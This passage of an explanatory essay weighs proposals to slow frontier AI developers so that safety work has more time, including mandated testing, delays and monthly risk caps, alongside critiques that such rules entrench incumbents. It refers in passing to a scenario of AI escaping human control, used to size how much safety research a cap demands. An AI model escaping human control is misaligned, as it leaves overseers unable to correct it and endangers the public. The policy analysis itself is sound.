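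Software is harder to defend in one respect, because each new flaw needs its own repair. Respirators don't have to be redesigned for each new pathogen, so governments can stockpile them long before any AI system demonstrates a dangerous skill. For defenses that take years to install, starting early matters far more than how long the leaders in AI stay ahead.

### Proposals to lengthen the head start

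Several proposals would slow the most advanced AI developers to give safety work more time. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies. Governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The AI Futures Project's options, as Gan describes them, include a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a nine-month delay before companies use new models for AI research. Another option is a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 percent a month.

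That cap is less strict than it sounds, because 1 percent a month adds up to 11 percent in a year and 21 percent in two, but it would still be hard to meet. In Gan's scenario of AI escaping human control, a company would need to spend at least 17 months using all its computing power for safety research. It has 30 months available, made up of the 18 that development would take at full speed and the 12 a rival would need to catch up if the company halted. If safety research proved less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could not meet the cap in time.

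Slowing leaders does not necessarily slow followers. If a leader pauses after reaching a dangerous capability, an independent follower will still reach it on the same date as it would have without the pause. The pause gives defenders more time before the next capability arrives, but it also lets the follower get closer to the leader. Shulman would prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month, but he points out that fear of a faster rival gives each country a reason to keep going. He thinks the great powers could slow down significantly if they found a way to limit that fear.

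Keeping a capability from spreading requires the followers to act too, or better protection against theft. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot reduced the hacking data in its model before releasing the parameters. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests, so this probably delayed the spread of hacking skills only slightly.

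Critics argue that such rules would entrench the companies already in front. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic is one of the leaders and could afford expensive assessments more easily than a small competitor could. Pilz and colleagues describe how leaders can keep customers after losing their technical advantage, because they can produce more cheaply and make switching inconvenient. A head start granted for safety could therefore become a lasting commercial advantage.

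The objection is strongest against rules that apply to every developer or that let the leading developers decide who gets access. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would burden the leaders first and leave smaller companies free to compete using older technology. Governments could also require the leaders to share defensive tools, so that hospitals and unpaid software maintainers benefit from the delay. But any rule that keeps a dangerous capability from spreading leaves someone with it, and during the delay the public depends on the leaders to behave well.
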